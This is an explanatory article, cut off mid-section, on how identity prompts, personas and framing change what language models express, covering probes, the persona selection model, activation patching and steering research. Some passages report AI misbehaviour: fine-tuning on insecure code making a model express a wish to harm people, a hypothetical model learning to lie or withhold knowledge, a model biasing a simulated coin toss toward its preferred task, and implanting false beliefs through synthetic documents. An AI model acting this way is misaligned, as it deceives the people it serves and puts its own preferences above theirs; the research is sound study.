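# How prompt framing and attention control steer what a language model knows

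## What does it mean to steer a model's knowledge with a prompt?

Prompt framing means steering a language model's answer by changing the words around a question, without changing the question or the model. A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text it is given to continue. The words around the question, called the *frame*, may indicate who is speaking, to whom, in what setting or with what emphasis.

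If someone asks a chat program "What causes the tides?", it will usually give a few sentences about the pull of the Moon and the Sun. If the prompt begins with "You are an oceanographer", the same model will probably also discuss the shape of ocean basins. If it begins with "You are a scholar in the year 1600", the answer will probably differ again, since Newton's theory of gravity was then most of a century away. People often use frames like these, but it is unclear whether adding a frame draws out knowledge that the plain question misses or mostly changes the tone.

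### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*, as the channel that connects the layers, with each layer reading it, computing something, and adding the result back in.

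Inside a layer, components called attention heads carry information between positions. At each token, a head gathers information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their *attention weights*, which depend on how well the vectors match. Feed-forward blocks then work on one position at a time. Researchers often think of these blocks as memories that release stored content when a pattern matches. Very roughly, attention can bring information about "oceanographer" from the start of the prompt to the position of "tides", and later feed-forward blocks then work on a vector that carries traces of both. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats.

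A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it processes text. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and it learns most of its facts this way. *Post-training* uses example answers and rewards to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. A *persona* is the character whose words the model is producing, and post-training gives the model a default persona, the *Assistant*. A developer can ask for a different persona in the *system prompt*, a block of text that comes before the user's message and usually applies to the whole conversation. An *identity prompt*, such as "You are an oceanographer", is a frame that tells the model who or what it is.

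Post-training probably also affects how strongly a frame influences a model. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with the much larger Qwen3-32B on the same maths problems, with both models answering in the persona of a kindergartener. Qwen3-32B had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the Llama model had not. A separate judge model picked the Llama answer as more kindergartener-like in about 50% of pairs and the Qwen answer in about 33%. The comparison shows that the same frame can influence one model more strongly than another, but it can't establish the cause, because two models from different companies differ in much more than one stage of training.

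### An answer is a draw

All of this fits into one line of notation. Call the question $x$, the frame $c$ and the answer $y$. Then

$$y \sim p(y \mid c, x),$$

which means that the answer is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the frame and the question. The weights shape the distribution too, but they stay fixed, so they don't appear as something the prompter can vary. (Oh and colleagues use nearly the same notation, with the persona and the problem together as the context.)

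Every answer is given under some frame. Even the plain question about the tides has one, in which the Assistant speaks to an unknown user. Comparing one answer from the oceanographer with one from the Assistant shows very little, because two draws under the same frame would also differ. A fair comparison needs many draws under each frame and a *control frame*, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant identity ("You are a carpenter"), to show how much any change of wording would alter the answers.

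### What a model holds and what it states

*Latent knowledge* is information that someone can recover from a model's weights or internal activity, whether or not the model states it. *Expressed knowledge* is what the model states in its answer. Framing a question differently can draw out more of what a model knows only if the model has latent knowledge that it doesn't express when asked plainly.

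Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured that gap for simple facts. They took about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books, and put them to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model mark each one right or wrong, and added the correct answer by hand if it had never come up. Then they compared different ways of scoring the candidates. For a question $q$ and a scoring rule $S$,

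$$K(q; S) = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which } S \text{ scores the right answer higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}.$$

A $K$ of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

Some of the scoring rules used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model had to judge the answer. Another rule used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. This probe was trained to predict whether an answer was correct, on questions separate from the test questions. It did better than the best of the other rules in all twelve combinations of model and type of fact, by 40% on average. The improvement ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

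One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine of the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" second from last. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples.

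*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by averaging over paraphrases of a question, but its experiment used only one wording of each question to save compute. The experiment therefore shows a gap under one framing, and doesn't establish whether another would have closed it.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most so-called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the margin between the model's own scores for YES and NO already reached 0.89. That margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it favored YES every time.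 Adjusting a single number, the cutoff between YES and NO, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect and worked in almost exactly the same way. In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's advantage over the margin fell to 0.008.

A better answer does not prove that a prompt has drawn on deeper knowledge, because new wording can fix an answer merely by correcting a bias toward YES. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order, accuracy closely tracked the position of the line (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ordering of the margins changed far less.

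This probably doesn't overturn the result of Gekhman and colleagues. $K$ depends only on the *order* of the candidate answers to a question, so a misplaced dividing line can't lower it, and their comparison already included the model's own True judgements. Checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt is also a different task from recalling who published a record. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the task and the model.

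Much larger models also have a gap, on a looser measure. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only model outputs, so they could include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could produce it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model could answer four questions about it, made up of two phrasings each of a direct question (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and its reverse (which band played its first gig at that club?). The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall a quarter to a third. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, since a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four out of four to count as known.

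In the check most relevant to framing, Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural versions. They found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. Restoring a hundred or so words of the fact's original surroundings helped a great deal, but those words also narrow down the possible answers.

### What a frame can't supply

When a model's weights are fixed, everything in its answer comes from the weights, the prompt or chance. A frame can therefore change which knowledge the model uses, but it can't supply a fact that neither the weights nor the prompt contain. For example, "You are an oceanographer" contains no facts about oceanography. If the training data didn't include the height of last Tuesday's tide in a small harbour, that prompt can't supply it. The model may well give a height anyway, and the frame may make the invented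 figure sound more professional.

"Contain" is meant broadly here, because a model can also work things out. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering let a model recover 40–65% of the facts it had encoded but could not recall directly. The model also recovered 5–20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test, presumably in part through inference or lucky guessing.

A prompt with no facts in it might still help if it gets the model to search its own knowledge better. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show knowledge or ability that it has but does not show by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests four reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concludes that such models don't reason as well as they can by default when recalling facts.

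Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with facts that need no deduction. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On 1,000 short factual questions, accuracy was 20.6% with reasoning switched off and 26.2% with this filler. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, so length alone explained some of the gain, which is a good argument for control frames. Content also mattered. When they took the related facts from the model's real reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt, most of the benefit of reasoning came back with reasoning switched off. Invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

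Some prompts that look like frames are hints. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy. The method is useful for measuring how many errors are failures of recall, but the prompt writer must already know the answer.

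Even redirection has limits. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) offers a formal explanation of why short text prompts fail on long tasks and why long ones come to dominate the answer.

### Subject, viewpoint, behaviour

The *target* of a frame is what the prompter wants to direct the answer toward. It may be a subject (which part of the model's knowledge the answer draws on), a viewpoint (whose beliefs the answer reports) or a behaviour (how the model handles the question, for example by simplifying, hedging, refusing or leaving things out). The tides question shows why it is useful to distinguish these.

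| Frame around "What causes the tides?" | Main target | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| None added; the Assistant answers | None | This is the baseline |
| "You are an oceanographer." | Subject | More about basins, friction and tidal periods than a carpenter gives |
| "Keep the Moon in mind." | Subject | More about the Moon than a paraphrase gives |
| "You are a scholar in 1600." | Viewpoint | Explanations that people held then, and no Newton |
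| "You are a six-year-old." | Behaviour | Short words, missing steps, perhaps mistakes |

The scholar's answer should be judged by its faithfulness to the period rather than its accuracy. A faithful answer draws on historical knowledge that the plain question leaves unused, and it is less correct as physics. It is also easy to get subtly wrong. For example, Galileo's essay attributing the tides to the Earth's motion seems to fit the period, but he wrote it in 1616, too late for this scholar to know it.

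The six-year-old prompt is ambiguous because the same words can be used to request a behaviour or a viewpoint. "The Moon pulls the water" is a success for a parent who wants a simple explanation, but arguably a failure for a novelist who wants a child's actual beliefs. The instruction about the Moon is partly a hint because it names the main cause, so an answer that mentions the Moon is no evidence of better recall.

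### Documents, fine-tuning and activation steering

Three other techniques can produce similar-looking answers. One is pasting reference text into the prompt, such as a textbook chapter on tides. This supplies facts, which a frame doesn't. The distinction isn't sharp, because a frame like "In this world the Moon has no effect on the sea" also makes a factual claim.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how to implant false facts this way, using synthetic documents that take the fact for granted. Documents that agreed with each other and stated the fact directly worked best, and realism mattered much less. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this with stating the false fact in the prompt. Training a model beforehand to treat facts listed in its prompt as true worked better than prompting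 the original model. But the resulting belief gave way more readily under several turns of push-back than one from fine-tuning on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

*Activation steering* adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) uses the average difference between the activity that goes with a trait and with its opposite, and adds this vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt also acts by changing the residual stream, so the two methods are more alike than they look. But Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activity strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce.

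That may be part of why prompts do better on detailed targets. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting beat activation steering overall. Steering matched or outdid prompting on the coarsest targets, but fell further behind as the targets became more specific. On that evidence, a steering vector might be enough to make an explanation of the tides sound cheerful, but a prompt would probably work better for making the model explain them as a scholar of 1600 who has never heard of Newton.

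## Why would telling a model who it is change its answer?

A popular explanation is that a prompt such as "You are an oceanographer" gives the model evidence about who is speaking. Models learn from text by many kinds of people, and oceanographers, schoolchildren and conspiracy theorists write different things about the sea. A model can better predict how a passage continues if it can infer from the opening what kind of person is writing. On this view, a model given that prompt continues the text as an oceanographer would.

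Let $z$ be the kind of speaker. Then

$$p(y \mid c, x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid c, x).$$

The first factor is the chance that a speaker of kind $z$ would give the answer $y$ to the question $x$. The second is the probability that the speaker is of kind $z$, given the frame and the question. The sum averages over all the kinds. This is the *conditioning account*, since "conditioning" is the usual term for revising probabilities in the light of new information. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

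$$p(z \mid c, x) \propto p(c \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x).$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the *prior*, the probability of each kind of speaker without the frame, and $p(c \mid z, x)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the frame given each kind of speaker.

The first equation relies on the assumption that the frame $c$ affects the answer only by changing who seems to be speaking. Without that assumption, the sum would contain $p(y \mid z, c, x)$, which still depends on $c$. You could explain away any counterexample by defining narrower kinds of speaker, such as "an oceanographer who answers in French", but then the account would fit every possible result and predict nothing. It is useful only if the kinds stay fairly broad.

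### A worked example

Suppose a model's training text about a topic comes from three kinds of speaker: experts, lay people and the misinformed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Speaker | Prior | Chance of a right answer | Likelihood of an expert frame | Probability after the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| Lay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.208 |
| Misinformed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

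Without the frame, accuracy is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.51$. The last column is each prior times its likelihood (0.16, 0.05 and 0.03), divided by the total, 0.24. With these new weights, accuracy rises to about 0.74. The column of right answers does not change, so the model has learned nothing and has only shifted weight toward the speakers who tend to be right.

If the priors are instead 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, as in a model that post-training has already taught to answer like an expert, accuracy starts at 0.88 and the same frame raises it only to about 0.90. No frame could raise it above 0.90, because the best speaker in the example is right 90% of the time.

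An irrelevant identity also changes accuracy. If "You are a carpenter" has likelihoods of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it mostly suggests a lay speaker. In the first model, this frame raises accuracy from 0.51 to 0.58 because it makes a misinformed speaker much less probable. Someone who compared the expert frame only with the plain question would attribute the whole gain of 0.23 to expertise, even though the carpenter frame produces a gain of 0.07. In the second model, the carpenter frame lowers accuracy from 0.88 to 0.82. The account therefore predicts that the effect of an expert identity depends on which speaker the model would otherwise have continued as, and not that expert identities help in general.

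### From disagreeing authors to simulated characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions and a single author, and trained a small network on them (an LSTM, an older design than the one behind today's chat models) without labels showing who wrote each article.

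The network's own articles were about as mixed as the originals, with 31% fitting an A-type author, 33% fitting a B-type, and the rest fitting only an O-type. A probe identified the author type from the network's internal activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This is close to an identity prompt, although he changed the internal state instead of the text. The change specified the type of author and added no propositions about the encyclopedia's world.

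From this and other experiments, Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then influence what the model writes next. In one example, a version of GPT-3 continues a passage about someone called Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicts the bowling ball will land first, then explained why this is incorrect. So the model could produce the correct physics under both descriptions, and the description determined what Pat believed. These are two hand-picked samples, though, and Andreas stresses that such inferences often fail.

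The second claim looks weaker than the first. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) trained probes to detect what someone wants when they share something with a model, such as recognition for a finished project or an evaluation of it. The probes could read this from the internal activity of all six models tested, but three of the models did not act on it by default. Kwon studied the user's intentions, not the speaker's identity, so the result applies here only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a frame could change what a model represents about the conversation without changing its answer much.

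*Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes a related argument by comparing a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock and a person with plans, but the laws themselves have no plans. Similarly, one model can produce text from characters with quite different goals and knowledge. Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, retells a story from the essay in which a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The explanation is that the model was at first continuing an ordinary text about the question, and such texts often contain dumb answers. This is only an anecdote, and no super-smart AI contributed to the training text, so the model could only write as people imagine one would, or as the cleverest writers it had learned from.

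The same reasoning covers prompts that contain examples instead of an identity. In *in-context learning*, a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this as inference about a hidden concept that the examples share. They argue that the ability can emerge if pre-training documents are coherent over long stretches, because a model then benefits from inferring what runs through the whole document. They trained two kinds of network on a small artificial dataset with this property, and both could learn from examples in a prompt. The order of the examples affected the results, although Bayes' rule gives the same answer for independent pieces of evidence in any order. Either the networks only approximate the rule or they treat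 the order as evidence too.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several attempts to extend this theory or relax its assumptions. One treats the source of the text as a mixture of $N$ components and bounds the error after $\tau$ tokens of context by $\log(N)/\tau$. Doubling the context halves this bound, while doubling $N$ barely raises it. If anything similar holds for speakers, a four-word identity prompt is rather weak evidence of who is speaking, and a page written in an oceanographer's style should identify the speaker much better.

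### Truthfulness as a trait of the speaker

The worked example assumed that accurate speakers have recognisable features in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that truthful sources resemble each other, perhaps in their formality and the facts they agree on, so a model can group them into a truthful persona without anyone labelling which statements are true.

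The main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, and Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. While Alpaca was still reading a question, a probe could predict whether its answer would be true slightly better than guessing. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, where 100% is perfect. The same probe did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, so the signal came from the question itself. In the notation above, $x$ is already evidence about $z$, because someone who asks a question with a false premise is probably writing in a place where people give false answers.

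Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the rise. Training on a fifth of the available questions worked about as well as training on four fifths, as you would expect if training mostly selected a persona that the model already had.

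There are two reasons for caution. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions have a false premise and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to disagree. And on a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning transferred better, lowering the score to 31%.

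A smaller experiment tested where a truthful persona comes from. Joshi and colleagues invented four arithmetic operators and gave each a true and a false meaning, so that the true result of combining 3 and 2 might be 5 and the false one 1. They trained a small model on equations written by invented agents. In one dataset, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and other agents hardly ever did. The researchers then tested the model on new agents whose equations had covered only three of the operators. For the fourth, the model gave true answers for the agent who had been truthful so far and false answers for the untruthful one.

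In the other dataset, each of the original agents was right about different operators, so no truthful group existed. The model gave false answers for the new agent who had been right about everything, because the most similar agent in its training data happened to be wrong about the fourth operator. An expert frame may therefore fail even when the training data contains every right answer. It works only if the right answers came from speakers with something in common and the frame points to those speakers, not just to people who sound learned.

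The small model also seemed to work out both the true and the false answer before giving one. Just before it answered for any of the four new agents, a probe could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time. For the answer to an unrelated operation, the corresponding figures were below 50% and 26%. If large models work this way, an identity prompt mostly determines which already computed answer the model gives. Joshi and colleagues left that question open, and a four-layer network that does arithmetic is very different from a chat model.

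### The persona selection model

Chat models are more complicated because post-training gives them a default speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an account of this stage in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), among others.

In their account, a model learns in pre-training to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example pairs an input with a desired reply, which is evidence about the Assistant: characters who would give that reply become more probable, and those who wouldn't become less so. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and a system prompt or the conversation so far can shift the probabilities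 further. An identity prompt and a round of post-training therefore both change which Assistants are likely, but post-training supplies vastly more evidence. This may be why Oh and colleagues' Qwen model made a less convincing kindergartener than their Llama model did.

The best evidence for persona selection is that narrow training sometimes changes behaviour far outside its subject. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to write code with security holes began to express a desire to harm people. In their explanation, the model learned to act like the sort of person who would sabotage code unprompted. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since a person who writes it on request is only doing what was asked. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state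 that the United States has 38 states, which was true for a while in the nineteenth century. The names suggest a speaker from that period, even though they have no bearing on the number of states.

One objection is that the account fits these results too easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the training had merely made the model sloppy, someone could have called that a success for persona selection too. The reply is that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the flaws appear repeatedly in a few lines of code for no apparent reason. That seems fair for the code, and the bird names are even harder to explain away. But the account would have stronger support if it predicted results before they were known.

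Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look like any character. Some models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, first said this was incorrect and then said it was correct. They explain that the model was simulating the Assistant badly, just as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a chemist who is wrong about it too. This is plausible, but it makes their account harder to refute, because they can attribute humanlike behaviour to the persona and any other behaviour to a faulty simulation.

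Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on how much of a chat model's behaviour comes from its personas, which is an open question. At one extreme, the model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system, and only the characters that run on it have goals. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching between personas. They imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If post-training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to have Alice lie. It might instead learn to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, in which case the model withholds knowledge without any character being dishonest.

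One experiment counts against the simplest version of the account, in which post-training changes only the probability of each speaker, $p(z \mid c, x)$. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. In their example, it continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other 1% of the time. The pre-trained model typically stayed near 50:50 across variants of the test. If the simplest version were right, the user's coin should still have been fair after post-training. Post-training seems to have also changed what other speakers say, $p(y \mid z, x)$, so a persona that a prompt assigns to a chat model might carry some of the Assistant's preferences.

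In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure how complete this explanation is, and whether it will stay accurate as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

### The Pangolin experiment

If a name is evidence about the speaker, we should be able to teach a model about a character through description alone and later bring out the behaviour by using the name. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* with seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark responds to a country with its international calling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. They took *base models*, which have been through pre-training but not post-training, from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families and fine-tuned them on the descriptions,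 with no examples of any chatbot doing its task. The test prompt then named a chatbot and gave it an input, without mentioning its task.

Berglund and colleagues found that training on 300 copies of the same sentence about each chatbot had no effect distinguishable from noise. Training on 300 paraphrases instead raised the rate at which the largest GPT-3 model did the right task from 2% to 17% on average. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots raised this to about 37%, but worked examples without paraphrases gave no improvement over the untrained model.

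Marks and colleagues cite this as support for persona selection, and their summary says that a model told to respond as Pangolin responds in German, but the actual results were mixed. In the setup with paraphrases and worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model answered with opposites as Raccoon 70% of the time and with calling codes as Aardvark 60% of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. Oddly, GPT-3 models did answer in German on most inputs in a harder test, where one version of the prompt replaced the name with a description, such as the company that made the chatbot. The models had learned separately that the company made Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal, with the same model's average score ranging from 5% to 42% across seven formats.

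A further experiment shows that models had learned the descriptions even when their answers didn't reflect them. Berglund and colleagues gave a LLaMA model a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for replying in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while a model trained on the same text without them never found the larger reward.

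A name can activate behaviour that a model has only seen described, but not reliably. Even the smallest models could recall what each chatbot was supposed to do, but acting on the description was harder. The same gap may affect ordinary identity prompts, since a model can have learned a lot about oceanographers without being able to reason like one.

### Habits and added context

There are two alternatives to the conditioning account. Identity prompts may trigger instruction-following behavior learned in post-training, so that "You are an oceanographer" works as an order to write in a technical style, and the model infers nothing about who is speaking. Or the frame may only add context. The word "oceanographer" makes words like "basin" and "salinity" more likely, and it might do that wherever it appears in the prompt.

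The three explanations make different predictions, at least roughly:

| Test | Inferred speaker | Instruction-following habit | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "You are an oceanographer" with the byline "by an oceanographer" | Similar effect | Much weaker effect | Similar effect |
| Replace it with "You are talking to an oceanographer" | Weaker effect, since the speaker could be anyone | Different effect, such as a reply pitched at experts | Similar effect |
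| Try the frame on a base model | Works, often with more room to improve accuracy | Does little | Works |
| Look at traits that the frame doesn't mention | Change together, as they would in a real speaker | Change only if training rewarded it | Change only if closely associated with the words |

The bird-name result fits the first explanation best, because a habit of obeying instructions doesn't explain why a model would undercount the states by a dozen. But that result came from training, and a single line in a prompt may not work the same way. The Pangolin experiment is evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation, since base models with no instruction training showed some of the effect. Loose association between words can't easily explain the effect either. It might lead a model to write about calling codes after seeing the name Aardvark, but not to give the right code for a particular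 country.

Habit clearly helped, though. Worked examples from other chatbots taught the model to act out a description and roughly doubled its score, but only when the model had also read enough about the character it was supposed to be. The explanations are also compatible. Post-training may teach a model to treat "You are" as especially strong evidence about the speaker, which in the conditioning account means a sharper likelihood. A chat model might then respond to an identity prompt more than its base model does but gain less accuracy from it, because its default speaker was already close to an expert.

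## What happens inside the model when it reads an identity prompt?

The conditioning account describes how an identity prompt should change the probabilities of different speakers, but not which parts of the network make the change. Attention heads have to carry information about the identity from the prompt's tokens to the later positions where the model generates its answer.

Attention heads read only from earlier positions, so if the identity comes before the question, as it does in a system prompt, the model processes the word "oceanographer" the same way whether the question is about tides or tax. The vectors at that word can't depend on the question, so the model has to combine the identity with the question at later positions. The model stores what the attention heads need from each earlier token in the *KV cache*, so it can use the identity again as it generates each new token of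 the answer.

### Swapping activity between two runs

*Activation patching* means copying a piece of internal activity from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two landmarks. The model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and a matching prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". It then reads the Colosseum prompt again, with the vector at one layer and one position replaced by the vector from the Eiffel Tower run. Copying the layer-20 vector from the word "Tower" makes the model answer "Paris", so that vector held enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

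The parts of a model that activation patching can find depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair "The Colosseum is in" with several other prompts. An Italian translation would locate the parts that handle the prompt's language. "The Louvre is in" would locate the parts that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls. Comparing "good student" with "bad student" can likewise reveal only the parts that respond to that difference, and the result may not hold for other identities.

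Copying activity into a run that lacks a behaviour tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore it, while overwriting activity in a run that has the behaviour tests whether the original activity was necessary. The two tests can disagree because one part of a model can compensate for another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that do little until another head fails, then make up for perhaps 70% of the loss. Removing a part may therefore have little effect even if the model was using it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that conclusions can also depend on the choice of measurement and how the prompt is corrupted.

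### From the identity word to the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of one-word identities inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. The system prompt was "You are a [word] student", filled in with each of 16 words: four racial identities such as "Asian", four colours such as "White", four compliments such as "bright" and four insults such as "dull". The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The model answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

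For each of ten pairs of identities, Poonia and Jain selected the questions the model got right under the first identity and wrong under the second. They copied activity from the first run into the second, one component at a time, and measured how much the right answer's score rose compared with the average score of all four options.

The feed-forward blocks in layers 1–3 and the attention heads in layers 9–11 had consistently large effects. In the first feed-forward block, copying the activity at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position, but copying at that word did little in later blocks. The early blocks had no direct effect on the output, so their contribution must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early blocks turn the identity word into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers use to influence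 the answer.

When two prompts differ by one word, the model's activity can differ only at that word at first, and the difference has to reach the last position before the model can give a different answer. Poonia and Jain's experiment located the main steps in this process and found some evidence that they are connected. They found twelve attention heads with large effects, eight that raised the right answer's score and four that lowered it. Five of the twelve gave more attention to racial identity words than to the other kinds. When the researchers replaced the early feed-forward activity for a racial or colour identity with the activity for a compliment or insult, the heads that had favoured the identity word attended to it much less, so they were evidently responding to how the early blocks had processed the word.

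A head may attend more to "Asian" than to "good" without having learned a stereotype. The racial and colour identities had no consistent effect on the model's performance, and the attention patterns come from manually inspecting five questions per subject in one model.

The identities changed few answers, and the changes mostly cancelled out:

| First identity | Second identity | Right only under the first | Right only under the second |
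|---|---|---|---|
| Good student | Bad student | 272 | 245 |
| Good student | Sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| African student | British student | 197 | 195 |
| Helpful assistant | White student | 300 | 246 |

The model answered 27 more questions correctly, out of about 14,000, when complimented as a good student than when insulted as a bad one, a margin that 517 coin tosses could easily produce. The probability it assigned to the right answer was reliably lower under the insults, but only by 0.27 percentage points on average. Many of the changed answers were probably close calls that any small change in wording could have tipped. Using a paraphrase as a control frame would have helped to settle this.

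The choice of questions also weakens one of Poonia and Jain's conclusions. They copied activity from the helpful assistant into runs with a racial or colour identity, saw performance improve, and took this as a sign that such identities introduce a bias that hurts the model's reasoning. But they had kept only questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so the swap was likely to improve performance. On the 246 questions where the White student was right and the assistant was wrong, the same swap would presumably have lowered it.

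### Adding a persona to a task

People mostly use identity prompts for open-ended work, such as asking a model to review a design as a senior engineer. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked whether the effect of the persona and the effect of the task simply add up inside the model. The method compares four prompts. Suppose the persona X is Yoda and the task Y is to write a haiku about Monday mornings. The baseline persona is "a thoughtful person" and the baseline task is to advise someone who faces a difficult decision. Let $h$ be the residual stream at a given layer and position:

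- $h_{BB}$: a thoughtful person gives advice
- $h_{XB}$: Yoda gives advice
- $h_{BY}$: a thoughtful person writes the haiku
- $h_{XY}$: Yoda writes the haiku

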